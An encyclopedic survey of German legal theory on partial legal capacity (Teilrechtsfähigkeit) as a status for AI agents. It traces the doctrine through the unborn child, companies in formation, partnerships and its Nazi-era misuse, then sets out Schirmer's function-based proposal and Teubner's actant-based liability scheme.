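# Partial legal capacity (Teilrechtsfähigkeit) for AI agents in German legal theory

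## Legal capacity in German law and the entities that have only part of it

Partial legal capacity (Teilrechtsfähigkeit) is a status in German law for entities that can hold certain rights and duties but lack the general legal capacity of a human being or a registered company. Courts and scholars developed it for cases such as the unborn child and the company whose founders have not yet registered it. Jan-Erik Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, proposed giving the same status to AI agents, meaning software that decides and acts with some independence. Gunther Teubner, a sociologist of law, had already made a similar proposal based on systems theory.

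### Persons, things and the two capacities

German private law divides the world into persons, who hold rights, and the objects of those rights. Legal capacity (Rechtsfähigkeit), the ability to hold rights and bear duties, makes someone a person in this sense. Under § 1 of the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or BGB), a human being's legal capacity begins when birth is complete. The drafters did not explain what a person is. Steffen Augsberg observes in *Der Anthropozentrismus des juristischen Personenbegriffs* that they simply took human beings to be persons, and that broad acceptance of this equation is fairly recent. Roman lawyers classed slaves as things. Hellen Hetterich notes in *Mensch und „Person“* (2016) that as late as 1854, a man whom a German had bought in Brazil and brought to Prussia had to sue for his freedom, which he won.

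Legal capacity has never been limited to humans. A registered company is also a legal person, meaning an entity with general legal capacity, and Augsberg's examples of legal persons range from the state to a municipal swimming pool. A wider term, legal subject, covers anything that can hold at least one right or duty. Entities that are legal subjects but not legal persons have partial legal capacity. Legislators have been reluctant to use this intermediate category, as their treatment of animals shows. Under § 90a BGB, animals are not things, but the rules on things apply to them unless a special rule provides otherwise, and commentators agree that the provision does not make animals legal subjects. AI agents are more clearly treated as objects. Federico Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, describes the European Union as currently treating even the most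 advanced AI systems as products.

A person can hold a right without being able to exercise it. Capacity to contract (Geschäftsfähigkeit) is the ability to bring about legal effects by one's own declarations. A newborn has full legal capacity but no capacity to contract, so she can own a house, but her parents have to sell it for her. Harald Gödde, in *Die zukünftige Person im bürgerlichen Recht und der Beginn ihrer Rechtsfähigkeit*, calls legal capacity the precondition of every capacity to act, whether to conclude contracts or to answer for wrongs. An AI agent fits this scheme badly because it can negotiate a price but cannot own anything.

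The mismatch matters when an agent makes a decision that no human made. It might order goods on terms its operator (the person or company that uses it) never saw, or injure a bystander in a way its manufacturer could not foresee. Lawyers then look for a person to whom they can attribute the contract or the harm. If nobody is responsible under existing rules because the agent made the decision, there is a responsibility gap. Courts can extend attribution a long way before such a gap arises. Malte-Christian Gruber (2014), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, recounts a 2009 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court, about a man whose wife had used his eBay account to offer a "Cartier style" necklace. The court held that an account holder who fails to guard his login details must answer as if he had acted himself.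 How far courts could extend attribution for AI agents is disputed.

### The unborn child

Read literally, § 1 BGB gives the unborn child no legal capacity, but other provisions of the Code presuppose that it has some. Under § 1923(2) BGB, a child conceived before someone's death counts as born before it and can therefore inherit, so a girl born four months after her father's death takes a share of his estate just as her older brothers do. Most German writers infer a partial capacity from such rules. According to Gödde, they reason that every right in German law must have a holder, so someone must hold the child's entitlements until it is born. Until the 1960s, most denied the unborn child any legal capacity because they regarded the foetus as part of the mother.

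The unborn child has only a narrow legal capacity. It can acquire an inheritance but cannot take part in ordinary legal dealings, and its rights lapse if it is stillborn. Writers disagree about when it acquires these rights. Some hold that it acquires them at once and loses them if it is stillborn, others that it acquires them only through live birth, with effect back to conception. Gödde regards a version of the second view as dominant. On both views, full capacity replaces partial capacity at birth.

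Gruber also counts protection against prenatal injury as an instance of partial capacity. Under § 823(1) BGB, anyone who culpably and unlawfully injures another's life, body or health must pay damages. The case law on prenatal injury gives Gruber's view only limited support. In 1972 the Federal Court of Justice allowed the claim of a child born with brain damage after its mother had a road accident while pregnant (BGHZ 58, 48, cited by volume and page of the court's collected civil decisions). It reasoned that damage to the foetus becomes an injury to the health of a human being at birth, so it did not have to decide whether the foetus had any legal capacity of its own. Twenty years earlier, it had even upheld the claim of a child with congenital syphilis whose mother had been infected by a blood transfusion before she conceived (BGHZ 8, 243). At the time of the transfusion, there was no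 unborn child who could have had partial legal capacity. Gödde denies that the unborn child as such has a claim to damages. Inheritance law is the better precedent, although even there the legislature used a fiction by treating the unborn child as already born.

German law can protect a future person's interests before that person has any legal capacity. A testator may name a child not yet conceived as a later heir, and a mortgage can be entered in the land register in such a child's favour. Gödde refuses to infer any legal capacity from these rules. On his account, they protect the later acquisition of a right by someone who will have been born by then. His argument is a reason not to assume that a new legal subject must exist wherever the law takes account of something's interests.

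### Organisations between contract and registration

A company in formation (Vorgesellschaft) exists from the founders' notarised agreement until the entry in the commercial register. By statute, the limited company as such does not exist before that entry, but the founders already need premises, a bank account and often staff, so the courts treat the company in formation as an entity of its own kind. Diana Mădălina Mocanu (2022) writes in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* that the articles of association and the company statute apply to it, except for rules that require registration. It can conclude sales and employment contracts, to use Schirmer's examples, but it cannot offer its founders limited liability. The founders must cover its losses, and whoever acts in its name is personally liable. The Federal Court of Justice held in 1981 (BGHZ 80, 129) that its rights and debts pass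 to the finished company on registration. If the founders abandon the registration, they must wind the entity up, and if they keep trading instead, the courts treat them as an ordinary partnership.

Partial capacity is a convenient way to handle contracts made before a company exists, but other legal systems handle them without it. Under the Belgian companies code that Mocanu cites, founders who rent an office for a future company are personally bound by the contract until the company is formed and takes it over.

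The BGB originally treated unincorporated associations more harshly, because its drafters wanted clubs, political parties and trade unions to register so that the authorities could object. Under the original § 54 BGB, an unregistered association was "without legal capacity" and fell under partnership law, and anyone who acted for it was personally liable. The unions still did not register. Over the following century, judges applied the rules for registered associations to unregistered ones by analogy, giving them much of what the Code had withheld. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice accepted that an unregistered association can sue in its own name, but in 2016 it refused to let such an association appear in the land register under its name alone. The status ends when the members dissolve the association or register it.

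The largest change concerned partnerships. A civil-law partnership (Gesellschaft bürgerlichen Rechts) forms when people agree to pursue a common purpose, without any formality. Small law practices and building consortia often take this form. On the traditional view, the partners jointly held all the rights and owed all the debts. In January 2001, in a case about a building consortium and an unpaid bill of exchange (BGHZ 146, 341), the Federal Court of Justice held that a partnership that deals with outsiders has legal capacity to the extent that it acquires its own rights and duties in those dealings. To that extent it can sue and be sued. Gruber translates the court's phrase as "limited legal subjectivity". In 2006, for example, the court refused to let a partnership serve as the manager of a block of flats, and for years the land register had to list the partners' names as well.

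In 2005, four years after the partnership ruling, the court took a similar step for condominiums (BGHZ 163, 154). Flat owners in Germany own their flats individually and the roof, stairs and grounds in common. Before the ruling, a firm that repaired the roof contracted with all the owners. The court held that the owners' association has legal capacity so far as it takes part in legal transactions while managing the common property. The association could now hire the roofer, hold a bank account and pursue unpaid service charges, but the roof still belongs to the owners. The association comes into being when the land registry opens the title sheets for the flats, and it lasts as long as those sheets do.

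Legislation has since replaced most of this case law. A reform of partnership law in force since January 2024 removed the court's "so far as" qualification. Under the new § 705(2) BGB, a partnership can acquire rights and incur liabilities if the partners want it to take part in legal transactions, but has no legal capacity if they want it only to order relations among themselves. The partners of a partnership with legal capacity remain liable for its debts, and it must enter a new partnership register before it can acquire land, but the definition does not limit it to certain kinds of right. The same reform removed the words "without legal capacity" from § 54 BGB. Non-commercial associations that do not register are now associations "without legal personality", and the ordinary law of associations applies to them. In 2007 the legislature wrote the 2005 ruling into the condominium act (Wohnungseigentumsgesetz),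 including its restriction to management, and a reform in force since December 2020 removed that restriction. Under the present § 9a, the owners' association can acquire rights, incur liabilities, sue and be sued. Neither the partnership nor the condominium association is therefore still an example of partial legal capacity.

Augsberg points to § 2 of the Stock Exchange Act (Börsengesetz), which still uses the term and describes German exchanges as institutions of public law with partial legal capacity.

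### The history of an idea, and its abuse

The idea that legal capacity comes in degrees is older than any of these rulings. Eugen Ehrlich, an Austrian jurist and one of the founders of the sociology of law, published *Die Rechtsfähigkeit* in 1909. He defined legal capacity as the ability to enter into legally guaranteed relations, with the chance this brings to enjoy legally protected advantages, and he called his own definition vague. Legal capacity, he wrote, had developed over a thousand years and still bore marks of every intermediate stage. Gruber takes this as the starting point for a theory of many legal capacities, each more or less restricted, some of which might belong to non-humans. Ehrlich himself was describing legal history rather than proposing new statuses, and he wrote mainly about people and how their political, family, property and personal rights had varied with time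 and rank.

A technical definition followed in the 1930s. According to Mocanu, partial legal capacity is the status of a human or an association of humans that has legal capacity only under specific legal rules and otherwise has neither rights nor duties. Later literature usually credits this definition to Hans Julius Wolff, a scholar of administrative law whose *Organschaft und juristische Person*, a study of the legal person and its organs, began to appear in 1933. The book's date and subject make the attribution plausible, but they do not prove that the wording is his. More importantly, the definition includes individual humans, which mattered in practice in the Germany of the 1930s.

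Karl Larenz, who became a professor in Kiel in 1933, based graded legal capacity on race. In 1931 he had still taken the legal capacity of every human being for granted. According to Max Müller's *Karl Larenz* (2024), Larenz then replaced the person with the "Rechtsgenosse" as the holder of rights and duties in *Rechtsperson und subjektives Recht* (1935). The Rechtsgenosse was a fellow member of the legal community whose rights followed from a particular place within the people. Larenz proposed rewriting § 1 BGB so that only members of the people could have this position, and only those "of German blood" could be members of the people. He insisted that he was not denying anyone legal capacity as such. Foreigners by race were guests, he said, and in many respects on an equal footing, but this meant that they had only the rights their hosts allowed them. In June 1936 the Reichsgericht, then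 the supreme court, equated Jewish descent with illness or death, invoked the old concept of "civil death", and expressly revived the distinction between people with full legal capacity and "persons of lesser right". Lower courts reduced the protection of Jews in employment, tenancy and family cases.

Larenz undoubtedly supplied a doctrine that matched what the courts did, but scholars dispute how much of their practice he caused. Josef Kokert and Joachim Gernhuber regarded him as a teacher without practical influence, attacked by colleagues outside Kiel and never cited by the courts. Müller answers that the judgments he examined from those years cite hardly any academic writing, so the lack of citations proves little, and that well-known jurists such as Carl Schmitt and Theodor Maunz supported the idea of lesser legal status. This refutes Kokert's argument from the missing citations but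 does not show that any judge took the idea from Larenz, since a shared party programme would explain the resemblance equally well.

Hetterich places the National Socialist writers within a longer series of attempts to make legal capacity relative, and treats Julius Binder's work from 1907 onwards as the model for these attempts. Binder was Larenz's teacher in Göttingen. After 1933, the idea was used to reduce legal capacity instead of extending it. Capacity under specific rules is a gain for an unregistered company, which starts with none, but it takes capacity away from a human being, who starts with full capacity under § 1 BGB.

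After the war the courts continued to apply the concept to the unborn child and the company in formation, and Fritz Fabricius developed a theory of it in *Relativität der Rechtsfähigkeit* (1963). Fabricius distinguished general from special legal capacity. According to Gödde's summary, § 1 BGB governs general capacity, which extends to all rights, while each provision in favour of the unborn child creates a special capacity for the right in question and leaves § 1 untouched, so special capacity can only extend legal capacity, not restrict it. Gödde lists Larenz himself, who had by then written a standard textbook on civil law, among the critics of this construction.

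### A lasting status or a stage on the way

Mocanu sorts the examples by why their capacity is partial. The unborn child and the company in formation are entities "in the making", and their status is transitional by design. It is completed by birth or registration and is lost if that never happens. The partnership and the condominium association were complete from the beginning, but their capacity was partial because the law tied it to their purpose.

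The second kind has mostly not lasted, though one would expect it to. Gruber lists a dozen decisions after 2001 that further widened the partnership's legal subjectivity, and by 2024 the legislature had removed the restriction. For the condominium association, the change took fifteen years. This is probably because such restrictions burden outsiders, since a roofer or a bank cannot easily tell whether a contract falls within the other side's capacity. Mocanu adds that companies describe their objects so broadly that hardly anyone could show that a company had exceeded them, so a capacity that follows purpose soon covers nearly everything. The stock exchange is the exception, but its circumstances are unusual because a statute fixes its task and its supporting company can conclude the ordinary contracts.

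The unborn child and the company in formation often appear in the argument, but they are poor models for AI agents, which are not awaiting a birth or registration that would give them full legal capacity. Purpose-limited organisations are a closer model, but German experience with them suggests that a partial status expands unless its purpose can be defined narrowly in writing and outsiders can look it up. Mocanu therefore suggests registers that would record each AI system's purpose and the capacities it needs.

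## Schirmer's argument for a status that follows function

### The electronic person

Schirmer argued against the electronic person, a possible legal status that the European Parliament raised in its resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution envisaged creating the status "in the long run", so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots make their own decisions or deal independently with third parties. Schirmer overstates the resolution when he writes that Parliament called for this status to be implemented. In the wording that Kurki (2019) reproduces in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Parliament asked the European Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" all possible legal solutions, and the electronic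 person was one of them.

Hanzl and Reinisch (2021) report in *Rechtsfähigkeit von KI*, a chapter in an Austrian handbook, that 285 people from various disciplines opposed the idea in an open letter. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government, warned that those who deploy AI could use an electronic person to escape responsibility. By 2020 Parliament had changed its position. In a resolution that Mocanu discusses, it saw "no need" to give legal personality to emerging digital technologies.

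Schirmer took up the question before Parliament did, in the 2016 article "Rechtsfähige Roboter?" ("Robots with legal capacity?"). Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, cite it for the view that a robot is its user's representative. In 2019 Schirmer made this role part of a more general status, which he also applies to criminal law. He set it out in the article "Von Mäusen, Menschen und Maschinen" ("Of mice, men and machines") and in a chapter of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), edited by Wischmeyer and Rademacher. He summarised the argument on the Oxford law faculty's blog.

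### The humanization trap

The argument in the post has five steps.

1. Existing law leaves responsibility gaps.
2. Full legal personality could solve many of these problems, because the agent itself could then be a party to a contract or owe damages.
3. In Western legal systems, however, personality is above all a matter of morality. Morality demands that the law treat human beings, and to some extent human associations, as persons. There is therefore a presumption that a person also has specific rights and duties, and whoever wants to withhold one must justify it.
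4. If AI agents became persons, legislators would have to explain why agents should not enjoy the same rights and privileges as other persons. Schirmer calls this the "humanization trap".
5. Partial legal capacity avoids the trap because it does not rest on morality. The entity starts with no rights, and anyone who wants to add one must show that the entity's function requires it.

Schirmer's example is worker protection. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to check invoices day and night. German law generally limits an employee's working day to eight hours and requires eleven hours of rest afterwards. If the agent were a person working under instructions, the legislature would have to justify excluding it from these rules. That would be easy, since the rules protect health and the agent has no health to protect, but the legislature would also have to justify excluding it from rules on holidays,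 notice periods and so on. Under partial legal capacity, the agent has none of these rights unless someone shows that its function requires them, and checking invoices does not require rest periods. Both approaches lead to the same result here, but they differ when the arguments are inconclusive, because a person then keeps the right and a partial legal subject does not receive it.

The example also shows that the presumption in the third step is weaker for non-human persons than Schirmer suggests. Companies are legal persons, but only a human being can be an employee under German law, and nobody thinks that companies are owed an explanation. Article 19(3) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, gives domestic legal persons constitutional rights only as far as the nature of each right permits. Zobl and Lysakowski, two writers on Swiss law whom Hanzl and Reinisch discuss, accordingly assume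 that an electronic person would have no right to life or to a family.

His argument also depends on people comparing AI agents with humans rather than with companies, and there is some evidence that they do. Susanne Beck wrote in 2009 that if machines came to imitate human thought, they might have to be given comparable rights. Jens Kersten defended legal subjectivity for autonomous machines in 2015 and described the project as the "humanisation of machines". Forster and Rieder ask whether a robot with full legal capacity should be allowed to marry, a question people do not ask about limited companies.

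### Sophisticated servants

Schirmer decides which rights to add by the principle that form follows function, which he associates with the Bauhaus architects. Under this principle, an entity receives the legal capacities that its activity requires. A company in formation, for instance, can hire staff because the founding process requires it.

Schirmer describes present AI agents as "sophisticated servants". They do what humans cannot or do not want to do, and almost none of them purposefully pursue interests of their own. A self-driving car takes its passenger somewhere, and a trading algorithm trades for whoever deploys it. Both act autonomously, but on a master's behalf. Such an agent needs powers to act for someone else, such as the power to conclude a contract that binds its operator, but it has no interests that would call for rights against that operator. Schirmer accepts that agents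 may one day need protection from their masters, but he does not consider this urgent.

Other writers start from the same description and reach the opposite conclusion. Brigitta Zöchling-Jud, an Austrian private law scholar, argues that robots act only for the benefit of others and so do not need to own assets. She rejects the electronic person, both under existing law and as a reform. Thomas Riehm, a German private law scholar, holds that legal capacity presupposes a will to survive economically, which AI systems lack. As Hanzl and Reinisch report, he also objects to dividing legal capacity into parts and doubts that partial capacity would close every responsibility gap. Schirmer can concede Zöchling-Jud's point about assets, because a representative need not own anything. But he must still show that treating the agent as a legal subject achieves something that the rules on attribution to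 the operator cannot.

### A draft § 90b for the Civil Code

Schirmer wants a statute. In "Von Mäusen, Menschen und Maschinen" he treats legal subjects that are not persons as a catch-all group. According to Hanzl and Reinisch, an entity belongs to this group if it is a suitable "communicative point of reference". In his view, AI agents usually qualify because they take in information, process it and interact with their surroundings. Legal rules can therefore address them directly.

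Schirmer proposes a new § 90b BGB, which would state that autonomous systems are not persons and that the provisions on auxiliary persons (Hilfspersonen) apply to them by analogy unless the law provides otherwise. Auxiliary persons are people whom someone uses to carry out his or her own affairs. The wording closely resembles § 90a BGB, which states that animals are not things but left their legal treatment largely unchanged. Schirmer's provision would have a greater effect because it would apply rules written for people to AI agents.

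The draft fits his argument imperfectly. It would apply all the rules on auxiliary persons to AI agents by default, and anyone who wanted an exception would have to argue for it. Within the servant's role, then, Schirmer too subtracts rights instead of adding them. This probably does little harm, since these rules mainly determine when a helper's conduct counts as someone else's and give the helper few rights. More seriously, neither of the draft's sentences mentions legal capacity, so a court could read § 90b as commentators read § 90a and deny that AI agents are legal subjects.

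### A middle status or a small personhood

Mocanu doubts that partial legal capacity lies outside personhood. She relies on the bundle theory of Visa Kurki, a Finnish legal theorist. On the traditional view, a legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties. Kurki objects that this definition fits the wrong entities. Under some modern theories of rights, foetuses and animals hold rights, although lawyers do not usually class them as persons, and under others children hold none, although lawyers do class them as persons. He therefore treats legal personhood as a cluster of "incidents", none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself. Some are passive, such as having claims against others, and some are active, such as the power to perform legal acts.

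Kurki asks separately whether AI systems have value for their own sake, can be liable, and can act in commerce. In Mocanu's summary, a system without such value can hold claims only as the administrator of a project humans have defined. One of her examples is a bot that trades shares for an investment bank. In commerce, Kurki's theory places AI systems on a scale from tool through representative to legal person, depending on how much supervision they need. Schirmer's servant corresponds to the representative. Mocanu concludes that partial legal capacity "could actually amount to personhood, albeit as a smaller bundle".

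If she is right, Schirmer loses the sharp line between persons and other legal subjects, but he also needs it less. A person in Kurki's sense has only the incidents that the law confers, so personhood creates no presumption of equal rights. The humanization trap then becomes a claim about how lawyers and the public react to the word "person". The word may well matter. Forster and Rieder favour adding the electronic person to the BGB as a third category of legal subject, with partial legal capacity limited to what is useful and necessary. Their proposal is close to Schirmer's in substance, yet they conclude that e-personhood would be a paradigm shift and would blur the boundaries between humans and machines.

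Mocanu also criticises the bundle theory. If adding or removing one incident never makes the difference between a person and a non-person, the threshold of personhood looks arbitrary. She suggests a gradient instead, on which an entity's position depends on the kinds of rights it holds as well as their number, much as a colour depends on its mixture of red, green and blue. An entity could thus be a person for some purposes only. The gradient suits partial legal capacity, but it does not help a legislature decide where on it an AI agent belongs. Mocanu can imagine a threshold but not necessary conditions for crossing it, and she presents the theory as a first sketch.

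### Whether the trap returns

Even without a presumption in favour of equal rights, granting one right can be a reason to grant another. An agent that concludes contracts in its own name may need to sue on them, and one that owes damages needs assets to pay with. Once it owns assets, the question arises whether the constitution protects them. The civil-law partnership gained rights in this way. In 2002, a year after the Federal Court of Justice recognised its legal capacity, the Federal Constitutional Court held that it could invoke the constitutional guarantee of property. Because private law already allowed the partnership to own things, the court needed no moral argument about its worth.

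German scholars have begun to ask the same question about AI. Neuhöfer's dissertation, *Grundrechtsfähigkeit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), examines AI's capacity to hold constitutional rights. *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Hawighorst 2026) addresses it in a wider study of the grounds on which the law might recognise AI as a legal subject. Hawighorst examines patterns in legal culture, moral values, and interest and expediency. She agrees with Schirmer on worker protection, finding no need for morally based protective rights, whether against suffering or under tenancy and employment law. But she considers some constitutional rights, including the protection of economic activity, applicable in principle to AI legal subjects.

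The trap therefore remains, in a milder form. Granting rights that serve an agent's dealings tends to lead to further rights, but rights that protect a being's welfare do not follow unless someone shows that the agent has a welfare to protect. The pressure to make that case will also vary. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor argue that technological optimism encourages broad debates about rights for AI, whereas periods of scepticism narrow them to a few limited rights.

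Hawighorst's study also suggests that the reversed burden of justification does not depend on the term "partial legal capacity". She writes about an electronic person, but she too asks which rights and duties it would be expedient to confer, and she considers contract, liability, property and court proceedings separately. A statute that listed an electronic person's rights would place the burden of justification where Schirmer wants it. Hawighorst does, however, consider Schirmer's category of non-persons with legal capacity a contradiction in German doctrine.

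### Who decides what an agent is for

Schirmer infers an agent's function from the areas in which people use it. A company's articles of association, by contrast, state its purpose. Mocanu thinks that an AI system's function is largely built into it, and she proposes registers that would record the function to prevent abuse. Without such a record, the developer and the operator may differ on the function, as when a developer sells an agent for office work and an operator uses it to trade securities. If the operator's use determines the function, operators can extend an agent's legal capacity whenever they like. But if the developer's description determines it, the agent lacks capacity in the unforeseen uses that are most likely to cause disputes.

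In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Subjectivity*, Księżak and Wojtczak (2023) would limit AI's subjectivity to the domains where its social role justifies it. This avoids relying on either the developer or the operator, but outsiders could hardly tell in advance what an agent's social role allows. Hawighorst's more concrete proposal would restrict the status to autonomous systems at the "front end", where they deal with others. She also discusses a duty to register them. Each system would need a human representative and a defined "area of reason" (Vernunftbereich) in which it can act rationally by itself.

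General-purpose agents make the problem harder. Schirmer's car and trading algorithm each have one task, but an agent in 2026 may book a trip, negotiate with a supplier and write software for the same user on the same day. It is still a servant in the sense that it acts for someone else, but its function is to do whatever the user asks, which is too broad to limit its legal capacity. German commercial law allows a human representative, the Prokurist, to hold a similarly broad power, which is registered and covers almost every transaction involved in running a business. This works because a statute fixes the scope of the power and outsiders can rely on it. An AI agent could have a similar power, but the law would then give it a standard set of capacities instead of fitting them to its function.

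Humans' role in setting the goals has also become less clear since 2019. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI systems as software that works towards "human-defined objectives". Hanzl and Reinisch objected that future systems might set their own goals or adapt those they were given. The definition in the final Act of 2024 refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and no longer requires that humans define them. A system with implicit objectives need not have interests of its own, and a trading agent that learns to take risks its operator never wanted still trades on the operator's account. But such an agent is a "servant" only in that the operator bears the results of its conduct, and no longer in what it is trying to achieve.

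Schirmer allowed for such changes. He claims only that partial legal capacity "buys us time", not that it is the best solution. He compares it to what Germans call auf Sicht fahren, driving only so fast that one can react to trouble ahead. The comparison assumes that legislators can later scale back the capacity they grant, but the partnership's capacity only grew. Others take the same uncertainty as a reason to wait. Hanzl and Reinisch think that nobody can settle the question of the electronic person until it is clear what AI systems can do and what the law allows them to do. Hawighorst concludes that legal personhood for AI is feasible and could clarify some questions of contract and liability, but that it is not currently necessary and would require considerable legislative effort. Waiting also gives legislators time, and it takes less effort if courts can close the responsibility gaps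 with existing rules.

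## Teubner's route from actants to limited legal subjects

### From organisations to software agents

While Schirmer asks what an AI agent does for its operator, Teubner begins with an older sociological question about who acts when an organisation acts. He follows Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist who held that society consists of communications rather than people. On this view, a company is a chain of messages, such as orders, minutes and invoices, rather than its staff and shareholders, who can all leave while the company carries on. In *Rights of Non-humans?* (2007), a lecture that followed a 2006 article, Teubner explained that such a chain becomes an actor if it meets two conditions. The messages must include a description of the organisation, so that people can refer to "the company", and people must treat certain events as the company's own acts. For instance, when a manager signs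 a lease, the landlord and the tax office both treat the company as the tenant.

In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, a post on a German constitutional law blog, Teubner (2019) applied the same reasoning to software agents. He regards them as flows of information to which people, under certain conditions, attribute an identity and actions. In his view, lawyers should therefore look at the dealings an agent takes part in, above all the economic ones, and need not ask whether it has intelligence, a mind or feelings. He also uses the comparison with organisations to keep human traits out of the argument, since nobody thinks a limited company has feelings.

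The comparison works only if software agents can communicate. For Luhmann, communication requires information, an utterance that conveys it, and someone who understands it as an utterance. Suppose a buyer asks a software sales agent for a price and learns that 500 chairs cost €40 each if she orders today. She takes this as an offer, asks for a discount and receives another answer. For Teubner, this is full communication, although the exchange is lopsided and the agent may understand nothing. In 2007 he compared such exchanges to prayer, in which people address a partner and a sociologist need not decide whether that partner is real.

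Luhmann held that artificial intelligence manipulates symbols without forming meaning, and he accepted only humans and social systems as actors. Teubner went beyond this view by drawing on Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science.

### What Teubner takes from Latour

Latour uses the word "actant" for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to a course of action. An actant only has to resist people's plans in ways existing knowledge cannot fully explain, a quality Latour calls recalcitrance. It does not need consciousness or understanding.

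Teubner uses the concept to explain why people personify things. When people cannot see how something works, they can ask how it will respond to them instead of what causes its behaviour. Someone playing chess against the computer Deep Blue, for example, considers how it will answer each move rather than studying its circuits. Sociologists call this relation double contingency, because each side's choice depends on what the other may choose. Personification allows people to act even though the uncertainty remains.

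Latour applies the idea widely, and his examples of associations include regulations, equipment, cows and pigs. Teubner narrows it to actants whose behaviour people can treat as a kind of answer, because he thinks successful interaction is possible only with them. In practice, this means adaptable software agents and domesticated animals.

He also adopts Latour's "hybrids", associations of humans and actants in which the humans supply the communicative skills that the actants lack. Teubner argues that the association itself acts, not only its human members, because the non-human members influence the humans so strongly that the association develops its own preferences, much as a company's interests can differ from those of its managers.

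Latour and Teubner disagree about who admits new actors. Latour imagined a single collective in which all professions would contribute to one decision. Teubner finds this unrealistic because the economy, politics, law and science each apply their own criteria. Early trade unions, for instance, had political power without being legal persons. Many economists deny that a firm is an actor, while courts grant it constitutional rights. Software agents might likewise be accepted as actors in some markets, and perhaps in court, but probably not in politics or religion.

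It follows that lawyers can confer legal capacity selectively, for some settings and not for others. Teubner thus reaches partial legal capacity without relying on the unborn child or the company in formation. He discusses both animals and AI agents as new legal actors but distinguishes between them. He argues that rights for animals protect them from society, whereas legal status for software agents creates new centres of economic power from which society needs protection. Schirmer's refusal to give agents rights for their own sake fits this view.

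Teubner's theory explains how non-humans can become legal actors better than it explains why they should. His lecture opens with a church court in Autun that tried the local rats in 1522 for eating the barley crop. Their lawyer raised so many procedural objections that the rats won by default. The case shows that lawyers can personify almost anything, but it doesn't justify doing so. Teubner therefore gives a separate reason for personifying software agents, which is that people delegate decisions to them.

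### The test for legally relevant autonomy

In the 2019 post, Teubner holds that a software agent acts autonomously in the legal sense if it meets three conditions:

1. Its program requires it to choose between alternatives.
2. It must make this choice by optimising several criteria.
3. A programmer can neither explain its behaviour afterwards nor predict it, and can only correct it after the event.

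A drinks machine fails the first condition because it releases whatever the customer has selected. A program that always orders from the cheapest supplier makes a choice but applies only one criterion. A purchasing agent that weighs price, delivery time and reliability in ways its developers cannot reconstruct meets all three conditions.

Teubner deliberately sets a low threshold, which does not require rational action, learning, self-awareness or a "digital conscience". He argues that if the law waited until only the programs themselves could correct their errors, people harmed in the meantime would go uncompensated. He bases his test on the problem of responsibility that arises when someone opens up a choice under uncertainty and hands it to a non-human, whatever else the agent can do.

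Teubner (2018) worded the test differently in an English summary in *Digital Personhood?*, requiring agents to "pursue their own goals" and make unpredictable decisions. The purchasing agent passes the 2019 test but might fail this one, since it pursues its operator's goals. The 2019 version suits his argument better, because a decision can escape human control even when a human has set the goal.

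### Three risks and three statuses

In the longer article *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, Teubner (2018) rejected full personification of AI agents and matched a separate legal status to each of three risks. In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner (2023) illustrated these risks with three cases.

The autonomy risk arises when a clearly identifiable agent makes its own decision. In one case, a Hong Kong investor sued a broker for $23 million after losing more than $20 million on a single day in February 2018. The lawsuit concerned K1, a trading system that searched online sources for signs of investors' mood and used them to predict the prices of US stock futures. Beckers and Teubner argue that if all the humans involved had observed their duties, nobody would be liable under current law. Teubner would make the agent a limited legal subject. It could conclude contracts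 on its operator's behalf, and its misconduct would count as a breach for which the operator is liable.

The association risk arises when humans and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. Beckers and Teubner adapt the Panama Papers case, in which an international consortium of journalists used software to sort and select documents about offshore companies. In their version, the investigation accuses an innocent company, and nobody can tell whether a journalist or the software made the mistake. Teubner would treat the association as a single actor in such cases. A court would assess its combined conduct, and the association itself could be a party to a contract. He described this in 2019 as an untested alternative.

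A network risk arises when many agents react to one another. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes. American prosecutors later accused the trader Navinder Sarao of placing sham orders to mislead other traders' algorithms. According to Beckers and Teubner, however, most of the damage seems to have come from similarly programmed algorithms that reinforced one another's trades. In such a case, each algorithm can work correctly while all of them together cause a disaster. Teubner therefore proposes that the law define a risk pool instead of searching for a responsible actor. Anyone whose conduct or software fell within the pool would become a compulsory member and share the liability.

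Only the first of these statuses makes the AI agent itself a legal subject. In the second, the subject is the association, and in the third it is at most the pool. Teubner's English summary nevertheless describes all three as limited legal personhood.

Beckers and Teubner have since turned the scheme into a theory of liability. They adopt a distinction from computer science between individual, hybrid and collective machine behaviour, but deny that technology alone determines legal status. They place "socio-digital institutions" between technology and legal status, meaning settled expectations about how algorithms behave in a given social role. Their book *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes vicarious liability for individual agents, enterprise liability for human-machine associations and collective funds for interconnected systems.

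In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, a heavily revised German edition, Beckers and Teubner (2024) would make human-machine associations full legal subjects only through future legislation. Teubner had also left recognising the association as a holder of rights and duties to future law in his English summary of 2018. For courts applying existing law, Beckers and Teubner propose "network liability", which treats the association as a network whose members share the liability. They keep the limited legal subject for individual agents.

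### Parts of a person and partial persons

Some technology affects legal outcomes without needing a legal status of its own. Gruber therefore distinguishes partial legal subjects from technical parts of a human legal subject. His model for a technical part is the eBay account in the necklace case. The Federal Court of Justice held the husband liable for what his wife did through the account, thereby treating it as an extension of his person. The account has no rights or duties, but it expands what its holder is responsible for. He can respond by choosing a better password or buying insurance.

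Gruber accepts such extensions only where nobody can sensibly separate the human's responsibility from the technology, and he doubts that the eBay account met this condition. The court also limited the idea in 2011, when it refused to hold an account holder to a contract that someone else had made through the account without permission.

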